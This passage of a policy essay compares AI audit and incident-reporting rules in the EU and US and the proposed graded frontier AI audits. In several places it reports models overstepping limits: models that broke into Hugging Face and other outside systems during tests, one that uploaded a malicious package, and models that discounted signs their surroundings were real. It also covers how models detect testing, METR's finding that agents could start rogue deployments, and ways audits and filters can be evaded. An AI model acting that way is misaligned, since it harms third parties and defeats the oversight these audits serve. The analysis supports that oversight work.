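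Missing standards justified postponing the duties that depend on them, such as the assessment of accuracy, but not all the others. An exam board, for example, does not need a standard to keep logs or to tell pupils that software helped to mark their essays. The open-ended exemption for old systems is even harder to defend, because a company could reasonably have two or three years to make an old system comply.

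### General-purpose models

The delay does not cover general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and often form the basis of other companies' products. Since August 2025, providers have had to document these models, give information to companies that build on them, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models released before then have until August 2027 to comply.

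Providers of models that may pose "systemic risks" must also evaluate them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Computing power is a rough measure of capability, so the extra scrutiny again does not depend on how opaque a model is.

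Several leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, agreeing to have qualified independent evaluators test models with systemic risk. The Act itself doesn't require outside evaluation. The code makes exceptions when a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or when the developer can't find suitable evaluators. Developers choose the evaluators, so the AI Office's own powers are an important backup.

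Those powers began on 2 August 2026. Stan reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Gao adds that the Commission has opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The need for these channels was already clear. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. If he is right, the duty to report serious incidents either didn't cover the break-in or didn't work.

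Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Euronews published *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) in October, and in late November Uuk (2026) reported in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. Meanwhile, civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement. It is unclear whether the AI Office has opened formal proceedings against any developer. Four months is too short to judge the office by fines, but it has begun asking questions much faster than New York's regulator did.

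### Yearly audits of very large platforms

The Digital Services Act covers online platforms and search engines, including the algorithms that recommend posts and target advertisements. Its audit duty applies to services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population (Gjorgjiev, de Vries and van Rietschoten, 2026). Before the audits began, critics often questioned whether the reports that platforms published about themselves were accurate and complete (Zornetta, *Beyond Self-Reporting*, 2026).

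Under Article 37, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, each of these platforms must hire an independent organisation at least once a year to check whether the platform has met its duties. The auditor must have no conflict of interest and must not recently have sold the platform other services related to the matters it audits. The platform must give the auditor access to relevant data and premises, and must not obstruct the work. It later publishes the report, with confidential information removed, and its response to any recommendations.

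Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence*, offer a way to compare these arrangements. They grade an auditor's independence from 0 to 3:

- 0 for self-review
- 1 for a second team in the same reporting line
- 2 for a separate organisation that the audited company pays
- 3 for one that somebody else appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access

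An exam company's self-assessment would score 0 or 1, a platform audit 2, and an inspection by the AI Office 3. Ghanem and Al-Bander warn that independence doesn't make up for poor audit design, a problem that appears in the published reports.

Nineteen providers published the first round of reports at the end of 2024. The second round covered 21 platforms and two search engines, according to KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026), a comparison by a firm that sells such audits. For each duty, an auditor can reach a positive conclusion, a positive one with comments or a negative one. Under the European Commission's audit rules, one negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative. A platform with 40 duties and an independent 3% chance of failing each would have about a 70% chance of a negative overall opinion. The number of negative opinions is therefore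 a poor measure of how well platforms behave. Readers learn more from the conclusions on particular duties and the tests behind them.

Critics have found faults in both. DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025) finds that auditors sometimes failed to reach conclusions they should have reached. They also seemed reluctant to interpret the law or to meaningfully assess the risks that platforms create for society, especially through their recommendation algorithms. Platforms supplied some of the compliance benchmarks. Suppose the law requires a platform to handle complaints promptly, and the platform defines "promptly" as within 30 days. An auditor who checks only whether the platform met that target could pass it even if people wait a month.

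Solarova and Pecher (2026) examined how auditors had tested compliance with three rules, on profiling children, explaining recommendations, and using sensitive data to target advertisements. They found that the audits used inconsistent methods and lacked technical depth, and they proposed testing algorithms with simulated users. An auditor could, for example, create two sets of accounts that differ only in whether they watch videos about depression, then compare the advertisements each set receives. This needs only black-box access. Reading the platform's policy on sensitive data would tell an auditor what the platform intends to do, but not whether its algorithm targets the same people in another way.

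Platforms choose and pay their auditors, which may explain some of this caution. Vague duties probably contribute too, since an accountant can check a deadline far more easily than a recommendation algorithm's effect on public debate. Still, researchers could find these weaknesses because the platforms had to publish the reports. Providers don't have to publish their self-assessments under the AI Act, so nobody will be able to examine them in the same way.

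The Omnibus now connects the two laws. When a very large platform contains an AI system, the platform's own risk assessment and yearly audit become the starting point for checking that system under the AI Act. The AI Office can still investigate afterwards, but regulators need the company's consent to use information gathered under one law to enforce the other. Starting from the existing assessment and audit keeps platforms from paying for the same check twice. But if an auditor never tests a recommendation algorithm, the AI Office may start with no independent evidence about it.

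## State and federal laws on frontier AI in the United States

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require the largest developers of frontier AI to hire an outside auditor every year. California and New York already had laws on frontier AI, but those rely on developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. A bill in Congress would have government-licensed organisations judge whether the plans are good enough. The European Union, by comparison, leaves outside testing of the most capable AI models largely to a voluntary code.

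All four measures use computing power and money, rather than opacity, to decide which companies to cover.

### The evidence dilemma

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of frontier developers. He asked three experts to lead a study of what the state should do instead. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from what an international scientific review had called the "evidence dilemma". Lawmakers who act on little evidence may pass useless or unnecessary rules, but waiting for more may leave society unprepared for a sudden jump in what AI can do.

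In 2025, researchers had clear proof that people used AI for scams and that models produced biased and false statements. Evidence of risks from hacking, biological attacks and loss of control over a model was growing but unclear. Some experts thought these dangers were decades away, while others thought they could cause harm across society within months.

Bommasani and colleagues proposed a "trust but verify" approach, in which the state lets developers design their own safety measures because they know their models best. In return, developers disclose what they do, and other people check it through third-party evaluations, whistleblowing and incident reports. These disclosures and checks give lawmakers evidence for writing better rules later.

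Requiring disclosure first is better than passing strict rules at once only if the evidence arrives in time often enough. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of being real and, if real, would do 200 units of harm. Strict rules prevent that harm but impose a burden of 10 units. Disclosure imposes a burden of 1 unit, and if it reveals the danger in time, lawmakers then pass the strict rules.

| Policy | Cost if the danger is real | Cost if it is not | Average cost |
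|---|---|---|---|
| Strict rules now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Wait | 200 | 0 | 20 |
| Disclosure that reveals the danger 70% of the time | 68 | 1 | 7.7 |
| Disclosure that reveals the danger 40% of the time | 125 | 1 | 13.4 |

With these invented numbers, disclosure is better than strict rules only if it has at least a 58% chance of revealing the danger in time. That chance falls if developers overlook or omit bad results, so the case for trusting them depends on someone verifying what they disclose.

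Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell criticised the demand for evidence before regulation in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They argued that a high standard of proof can become a reason for delay, especially when the companies facing regulation control most of the evidence. The first rules, they concluded, should therefore aim to produce evidence. Bommasani and colleagues accept much of this. They describe how suppressing independent research on tobacco weakened efforts to protect consumers, and they count modelling and reasoning as evidence alongside observed harm, since people can know that a nuclear weapon would be destructive without watching one explode.

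The criticism justifies rules that make companies reveal what they know. It is a weaker argument for restricting models, because regulators who lack evidence about a danger also lack evidence about which restriction would work.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, put much of this approach into law. It applies to developers that train a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of the duties fall on "large" developers, whose revenue in the previous year exceeded $500 million. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

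Before releasing a new model, the developer publishes a report on it, including the results of its risk assessments and the role of any outside evaluators. The developer also reports critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services. The law protects employees who warn about serious dangers.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act became law in December 2025. Legislators later amended it to follow California's template, but with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents. Advocates had wanted both states to require outside audits, but MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that neither final law requires them.

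*Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that favours stronger rules, argues that SB 53 has no systematic way to check whether companies keep their promises. The state has to rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The Illinois law tries to correct this weakness.

### Illinois adds an auditor

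Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in early July 2026. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's analysis, its definitions and thresholds closely follow those in California and New York. The main differences between the three state laws and the federal bill are:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | Federal FRONTIER Act (a bill) |
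|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | Up to a year after it becomes law |
| Compulsory outside audit | None | None | Yearly from January 2028 | Yearly, plus licensed verifiers for the largest developers |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation per day |

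Developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding year must hire an independent third party to check their compliance with the Illinois act, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*. The act also sets rules on what the auditor may see and on how developers report, keep and publish the results (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act.

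Large developers also send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. These summaries matter because a company may use a powerful model for months before the public sees it. Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026) adds that developers must report critical incidents to both that agency and the attorney general. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the reporting deadline shortens to 24 hours.

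As in the EU's platform audits, the audited company writes much of the standard itself. Suppose one company promises to test every month whether its model can help with biological weapons, and misses one of the twelve tests. Its auditor should report a lapse. A second company promises to test "where appropriate", decides that no test is appropriate, and passes. The second company gets a cleaner report even though its model was tested less. If customers and journalists compare only the verdicts, companies will learn to promise less.

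The audit would still catch a company that advertises a demanding safety plan and ignores it. This improves on SB 53, under which an employee might have to risk their career to reveal the same thing. MultiState points out that the 2028 start gives auditors about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. But several generations of models will come out before the first compulsory audit.

### Voluntary verification in California

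California chose a different form of outside checking in September 2026, when Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405. SB 813 provides for independent verification organisations that developers can use voluntarily. AB 1405 sets up a registry of AI auditors. An early version of AB 1405 also let the public report misconduct by registered auditors, which could help a regulator notice an auditor that passes every developer it audits.

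To attract developers to a voluntary scheme, an early version of SB 813 let them use a model's certificate as a defence against lawsuits over injury or property damage. Legislators changed that protection before the bill passed. Under the early version, if a certificate is worth hundreds of millions of dollars in court and developers choose who issues it, they will look for the most lenient verifier. An injured person would then bear the loss from a mistake by a verifier they had no part in choosing.

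Without a strong reward, though, the companies most likely to volunteer are those that expect to do well. Suppose 8 of 10 developers have sound safety practices, and 6 of those 8 apply for verification, while the 2 with poor practices do not. Every applicant passes, but the scheme has not examined either of the companies that most needed it. California's registry could help buyers find a competent auditor, but it does not require anyone to hire one.

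### The FRONTIER Act

On 23 July 2026, a group in the House of Representatives led by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a national version of these rules. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act. The *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) sets up two kinds of outside check.

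The first is a yearly compliance audit, as in Illinois. It applies to a developer of models above 10²⁶ operations if, over the past 36 months, the developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A company with $3 billion in AI spending and $100 million in revenue over that period would need this audit, but Illinois's revenue test would exempt it.

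The developer pays the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and payment can't depend on the result. The auditor has access to all the records, staff and systems reasonably necessary for the audit. The developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make it harder to steal a model, but tight limits on notes could make it hard for an auditor to defend an unwelcome finding later.

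The report must state whether the developer substantially complied with its own framework, explain any important departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days. The bill is unclear about how much of the report officials would see. One provision gives them the redacted version, while another requires the developer to send the Commerce Department an unredacted copy of anything it redacts for publication.

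The other check applies to "very large" developers, which have had more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. These companies must retain a verification organisation licensed by the Commerce Department. It judges whether the developer's safety measures are adequate, as well as whether the developer follows them, so a company couldn't pass by promising very little. The process would work like this:

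1. At least every six months, the verifier sends its report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.
2. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will correct any faults.
3. The verifier has another seven days to say whether those corrections are enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the developer sends the department a summary that includes the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.
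5. If new information overturns an earlier finding, the verifier issues a further report within seven days of reaching that conclusion.

If a verifier finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend the model's development or use for up to 45 days. After that, the Secretary can order further suspensions of 90 days at a time, each based on new findings. Developers can challenge these orders, and ignoring one could cost up to $10 million a day.

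#### Judging what is adequate

The bill defines adequate safety as a state in which a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large each is. If a model would bring $20 billion in benefits and the catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, the model is acceptable only if the chance of catastrophe is below 2%. Nobody can measure such a chance accurately enough to distinguish 1% from 3%, so two competent verifiers could reach opposite conclusions from the same tests. In this example, the definition would also permit a 1% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster, which many people would find far too high.

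Verifiers have an incentive to be cautious. They lose their licence if a model they approved turns out to be inadequately protected, unless they had identified the fault and recommended a proper remedy. They face no comparable penalty for recommending too many corrections. However, the federal bill protects verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes, except in cases of wilful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. California's early SB 813 would have protected the developer instead. The federal approach seems fairer to victims, who could still sue the developer, but it makes the Commerce Department's willingness to revoke licences very important.

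The bill lets the department raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Bommasani and colleagues observed in 2025 that the computing power needed for a given level of performance was falling. If developers learn to build an equally dangerous model with 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to change the law to cover it.

#### What would happen to the state laws

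The bill would stop states from enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risks. Those are the central duties of SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. States could still apply general consumer and civil rights laws, protect children and set conditions for their own purchases of AI. Their attorneys general could opt in to receive the federal reports and bring cases under the federal rules.

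Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported in June that an earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan would have overridden state laws for only three years. The July bill sets no end date for the override and no separate start date, although developers would have up to a year to begin the main federal duties. If Congress passed the bill unchanged in December 2027, it could cancel Illinois's audits a month before they started and not require the first federal audits until December 2028.

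OpenAI has reportedly backed the bill. A developer might sincerely want outside verification and also prefer one federal law to several state laws, so its support is poor evidence of whether the bill is too weak. The bill's terms on state law matter more. A national standard stronger than the state laws could justify replacing them, but a permanent override prevents states from responding if the federal verifiers are lenient.

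The bill has not become law. As of early September, its official history on LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed only its introduction and referral to two House committees. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that month that Congress had no consensus and that President Donald Trump still opposed regulation. McDaniel's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) found lawmakers more willing to regulate but warned that doing so might take a long time. It is unclear whether either committee has acted on the bill since.

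### The first year of SB 53

SB 53 is the only one of these laws with a track record. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a long study published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace in November 2026, examines how to put it into practice. The study reports that dangers that were hypothetical when the law passed are now documented concerns. Models have found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and accessed outside databases without permission.

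The study calls SB 53 a critical first step but identifies three gaps. California needs more people and organisations able to evaluate models. It must ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The state must also settle basic questions, including which companies the law covers, how detailed their frameworks should be, and which incident reports officials should deal with first.

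The study's contributors are well informed but not neutral. Its lead writer, Scott Singer, was also a lead writer of the California report that proposed "trust but verify". One contributor has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another, who co-led the California report, now works at Anthropic. So their criticisms of the law are more persuasive than their support for its basic design.

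It is too early to say whether SB 53 has made any model safer. The law had been in force for ten months when the study appeared, and published frameworks describe only what companies intend to do. The public can't yet count the incidents either, because the Office of Emergency Services will not start releasing anonymised summaries until 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow*. In terms of the evidence dilemma, the law has begun to collect evidence but has given outsiders little of it so far.

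### The break-ins of 2026

A series of accidents in the summer of 2026 is a better test of what these laws would catch. The first disclosure came in July, when OpenAI said its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models had entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had done something similar, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

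Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) explains what went wrong in four cases involving the company's own models. Testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the models to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The company judged the behaviour misaligned because the models pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases.

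#### Whether companies would have had to report them

SB 53 was the only one of the three state laws in force at the time, and it probably did not require a report. Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* lists the kinds of incident that count:

- Someone tampers with a model without permission and this causes serious harm.
- A catastrophic risk becomes a reality.
- The developer loses control of a model, which leads to injury or major property damage.
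- A model deliberately evades its developer's safeguards.

None of the break-ins is known to have injured anyone, and any damage was far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The last category does not appear to fit either, because the models in Anthropic's four cases did not set out to deceive the company. They attacked the wrong targets through a connection that the testers had left open. A model could therefore break into several companies without triggering the main reporting duty in California's law. The laws in Illinois and New York will require faster reports, but if their definitions follow California's as closely as Davis Wright Tremaine suggests, they will probably leave the same gap.

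The FRONTIER Act does better on this point. It counts any "loss of control" of a frontier model as a critical incident, whether or not it hurts someone. But it doesn't define the phrase, and a company could argue that a model following its testers' instructions was under control the whole time. One of the bill's sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, seems to have seen a need for something clearer. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reports that after the Hugging Face incident he wanted to add rules on containing models.

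A simpler rule would require developers to report any case where a model gains unauthorised access to a system outside the developer's control. Officials would not have to decide what the model intended or wait for someone to get hurt. Some reports would describe trivial events, but reading those is a small burden compared with missing the first signs of a serious problem.

#### Whether an auditor would have prevented them

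A compliance auditor would have looked for the configuration error only if the developer had promised in its framework to isolate its tests from the internet. Even then, the auditor might have missed it. Suppose a company runs 400 test environments and 4 are wrongly connected to the internet. An auditor who checks 20 at random has about a 19% chance of finding at least one. An automatic check of all 400 for an outside connection would find all 4, and the company could run it daily without an auditor.

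It is therefore more useful for an auditor to ask whether the company has such a check and whether it works. The auditor could deliberately connect one environment to the internet and see how soon anyone notices. This test requires access to staff and systems, but not to the model's parameters. Deeper access might help explain why a model proceeded despite signs that its targets were real, which a network check cannot do.

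Licensed verifiers could have helped most after the first incident. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Department order an extra assessment of any very large developer when the risk changes significantly. With that power, officials could have asked the verifiers at every such company to check the company's test networks after the Hugging Face break-in. Several companies turned out to have similar problems, so a warning might have prevented some later break-ins, or at least revealed earlier ones sooner.

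The companies disclosed these incidents, which is some reason to trust them. However, the public knows only about incidents that a company or a victim noticed and someone chose to reveal.

### Too much too soon, or too little

Opponents argue that these laws burden a fast-moving field based on little evidence. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) warns of an emerging patchwork of state rules. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that the federal government has actively opposed state laws on frontier AI because it fears that overregulation will discourage development. The CSIS report also describes signs of agreement that developers should publish safety frameworks, and notes further bills in Michigan and Massachusetts.

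Complying with all three states' laws is less of a burden than it might seem, because one framework could satisfy most of the requirements, and a company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets California's 15-day deadline. The cost of the audits is uncertain, since nobody has done one under the Illinois law. If an audit cost $5 million in fees and staff time, that would be about 1% of revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold and 0.1% for one ten times as large. The smallest covered companies would notice the expense, but most start-ups and universities would be exempt.

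The Reason Foundation, which generally favours light regulation, accepts SB 53 because the law relies on disclosure rather than technical requirements or approval before release. No AI model is known to have caused a disaster on the scale SB 53 defines, so the law is mostly about harms that have not happened, although the foundation credits it with addressing demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical ones. A better defence of the law is that it requires little and lawmakers can easily reverse it. An early rule requiring every company to use one particular safety test would be much harder to defend, because companies might keep using the test after models had learned to recognise it.

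Other critics think audits and paperwork are far too weak for the danger. Some AI researchers fear that a future model could escape human control and kill a large part of humanity. If they are right, a report filed within 72 hours may come too late to act on, and a fine of $1 million is trivial for a company with $500 million in revenue. Roll Call reported that one safety group thought even the federal draft of June did too little. The bill's emergency orders partly address this objection because they could stop a model before it causes a catastrophe. But they work only if someone recognises the danger in time, and Bommasani and colleagues noted in 2025 that models could often detect when they were being tested.

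This objection shows that audits would not be enough against an extreme danger, but it doesn't make them pointless. Officials who want to stop a dangerous model need evidence that will stand up in court, and an outside verifier with access to the company's records can provide it. People who doubt the danger should also want such evidence, because it could show that stricter rules are unnecessary.

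From what is known so far, the state laws are more likely to do too little than too much. They impose modest duties on a few rich companies, and the incidents of 2026 showed that real failures can fall outside the reporting rules. The federal plan to have verifiers judge adequacy is harder to assess. It closes the loophole for companies that promise little, but it requires verifiers to weigh benefits against catastrophes before anyone can reliably estimate the odds. Regulators could begin with questions that have clear answers, such as whether a test network can reach the internet and how quickly staff can shut a model down, and leave the broader judgement until the tests improve.

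## The proposal for frontier AI audits with graded assurance

Illinois will require the largest frontier developers to hire an outside auditor every year from 2028, but readers won't know from the word "audit" how thorough the auditor was. One auditor might query a single model for three weeks while another spends a year inside the company, and both could report that they found no serious problems. *Frontier AI Auditing*, which Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors published in January 2026, proposes that auditors declare one of four levels of assurance for every audit. It is the most detailed design yet for auditing these companies. Many of its contributors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would gain business if developers adopted it, so the parts that are hardest to carry out deserve a close look.

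### Why disclosure is not enough

Brundage and colleagues want companies to publish more about safety, but they don't think publication can replace an audit. Companies have good reasons to keep some details secret. For example, publishing exactly how a filter recognises requests for help with a biological weapon would show people how to evade it. Other details mean little to non-specialists. Customers also can't test a model that a company uses only internally, even if it is the company's most capable model.

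A company that reports on itself has a motive to leave out bad results. Before two crashes of the Boeing 737 Max killed 346 people, American regulators let Boeing certify 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the regulator said they felt undue pressure from management.

An auditor could read the confidential material and publish only a conclusion, as accountants do with a company's books. But auditors need something definite to check, and Brundage and colleagues complain that developers' safety claims are often too vague to verify. Disclosure rules help by making companies commit to specific claims.

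### Why the audit covers the whole company

An audit can be right about one model and misleading about the company that built it. *Frontier AI Auditing* describes four ways this happens:

- The auditor tests the public chatbot, while staff use an internal version with fewer safeguards and wider permissions.
- After the audit, the company loosens a filter or gives the model a new tool.
- Each part is safe alone, but a user spreads a harmful task over several accounts so that every request looks harmless.
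- The public product is secure, but a thief can copy the model from a research server and run it without any filters.

Auditors would therefore examine the company's computing hardware and management as well as its models. If a company can't account for a tenth of its chips' working time, it may be training or running something the auditor hasn't seen. Interviews can reveal whether staff follow the written safety rules when a launch is running late. The break-ins of 2026 support this approach, because testing the models alone would not have found the faulty network setting in Anthropic's cases.

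Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, tested a similar approach on two much simpler systems, a company's document-tagging tool and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help. They prepared questions for everyone involved, from managers to the people affected, and assessed both how the organisation had built the system and how well it worked. They found problems specific to each system, and interviews with six experts gave the method some further support. But the researchers were testing their own method, and a frontier developer is a far larger and more secretive subject.

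### The four levels

Brundage and colleagues count a general-purpose system as frontier AI if its performance is no more than a year behind the best. Capability therefore triggers the audit, rather than opacity or the computing power that most laws use. Their AI Assurance Levels work like this:

| | Level 1: limited | Level 2: moderate | Level 3: high | Level 4: very high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | One system and the decisions about it | One or more systems and the company's wider practices | Everything the company does | Everything, including the monitoring equipment itself |
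| Access | Queries to several versions, some documents, a few interviews | Partial view of the model's workings, test logs, incident records, staff in several departments | All models and their parameters, training data, relevant internal messages | Tamper-evident records, hardware tests, unannounced visits |
| Taken on trust | Most of what the company says | That the samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | That well-studied cryptography is sound and nobody has a wholly new way to cheat |
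| Duration | Weeks to a few months | Several months or more | Several years | Continuous |
| Deception ruled out | None | Some cherry-picking of test results, but no elaborate fraud | Most concealment, including large secret training runs | Even small secret training runs and hidden systems |

The proposal recommends level 1 for every frontier developer and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. Its cost estimates, described as very uncertain, are $300,000 to $600,000 for a level 1 audit, $1 million or more for level 2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels. If level 2 costs $500,000 more than level 1, it breaks even if it raises the chance of preventing a $1 billion accident by 1 in 2,000. Nobody knows whether it would, but at these prices cost is a weak objection to auditing the richest developers.

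### One claim at levels 1 and 2

Suppose a company announces that its filter blocks 99% of dangerous requests. The filter is a small model that classifies each request and stops those it labels dangerous.

The level 1 auditors have four weeks. They send the system 1,000 dangerous requests from a widely used test collection, and the filter blocks 98.8% of them, letting 12 through. With a sample of this size, the true share getting through could be anywhere from about 0.6% to 2.1%, so the result fits the claim without confirming it. The auditors also point out that a determined person won't give up after one refusal. If each rewording has an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tries 50 has about a 40% chance of getting an answer. The auditors report no evidence against the claim for single requests, and they take the company's word that customers get the same filter.

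The level 2 auditors have five months and can see samples of the data the company used to train the filter. They find that the filter was trained on most of the test collection. They write 2,000 new requests, of which 80 get through, so the filter blocks about 96% of dangerous requests it was not trained on. They also compare the filter they tested with the ones in use and learn that the company has switched it off in a business product, where it slowed responses. If that product receives 10% of all dangerous requests, the company blocks only 0.9 × 96%, or about 86%, of the total.

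The company may correct the faults before the auditors publish. It could turn the filter back on in the business product and claim 96% instead of 99%. It could also make the filter stricter, which would catch more dangerous requests but might block more harmless ones. If the share of harmless requests blocked rose from 0.5% to 3%, a service with 10 million harmless requests a day would refuse 300,000 of them instead of 50,000. The auditors should report the share of harmless requests blocked as well as the share of dangerous ones, because the original claim omits the first and a filter that blocked everything would score 100% on the second.

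Even at level 2, the auditors could miss an unfiltered copy of the model that a research team uses and nobody mentions.

### When a finding expires

Under the proposal, each finding lists the conditions it depends on. For the filter, these might be its version, its threshold and the products that use it. If the company changes the threshold, the finding lapses or drops to a lower assurance level until someone repeats the tests.

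Auditors would check different things at different intervals. They might review management and safety culture once or twice a year, examine a training run or a serious incident when it happens, and use software to monitor the model's behaviour continuously for changes.

Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed how large a change should trigger a new review. If every change does, a company that updates its product weekly will never have a valid audit, but if only large changes do, small ones can add up. Suppose an update requires a new review only if it lowers the filter's success rate by at least half a percentage point. Ten updates that each lower it by 0.4 points would take it from 96% to 92% without triggering a review. Comparing each version with the one the auditors tested, rather than with the previous one, would prevent this.

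### Why the top two levels are not ready

At levels 3 and 4, auditors have to establish that the company hasn't left anything out, which is much harder than checking what it shows them. An employee could disable a safeguard with one setting or carry a model out of a data centre on a USB stick. Auditors could look for hidden training by tracking what every chip does, but reliable methods for this don't yet exist at the necessary scale.

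Secrecy is another obstacle, because the records that would show a company is hiding nothing are often the ones it most needs to protect. Zero-knowledge proofs are a partial cryptographic solution that lets a company prove a statement about its data without revealing the data, but they still take too much computation to be practical for frontier models. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried another method, in which sealed hardware keeps the model secret from the evaluator and the tests secret from the company. They tried it only with small models that were not in commercial use.

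In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if companies and governments soon invested heavily. Level 4 is modeled on arms control, where each side assumes the other will cheat if it can. Its main use might be to verify an agreement between the United States and China. Some parts of level 3 need no new technology. For example, companies could offer rewards to whistleblowers or let auditors work permanently in their offices, as American regulators do at nuclear plants and the largest banks.

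### What outside evaluators see now

At the start of 2026, most outside evaluators had no more access to AI models than an ordinary customer. A few had deeper access. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body with more than 100 technical staff and a budget of £66 million a year, tested models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. It and its American counterpart found safety faults that the developers then fixed. METR, an American non-profit that studies what AI agents can do, and Apollo Research, which specialises in tests for deception, also ran pilots with developers.

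According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, these arrangements had at most let evaluators query models, read the models' written reasoning, test versions without the usual refusals, see a few internal documents, conduct one staff interview and receive private assurances from the companies. Evaluators rarely had more than a few weeks, and often only days. Contracts were confidential, and developers had substantial influence over what evaluators could publish. Some companies mentioned outside tests without naming the testers.

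METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) went further, assessing over one month the dangers of AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company let METR test its most capable internal models and read their unedited reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) adds that the companies shared non-public information, such as how they used these models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run on their own without people knowing.

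According to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, a summary of METR's own posts, METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies then kept some control over publication because they could approve the non-public evidence. But METR also stated that, apart from the redactions noted in the report, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers who trust METR can rely on that statement without seeing the missing passages. The companies also deserve credit for letting such an unwelcome conclusion appear.

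The exercise was broader than a level 1 audit because it covered internal models at four companies, but a month is short for a level 2 audit. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, which ran from August to October. Apollo Research (2026) warned in May that without deeper access, outside evaluators might soon be unable to verify claims that a company can keep its models under control.

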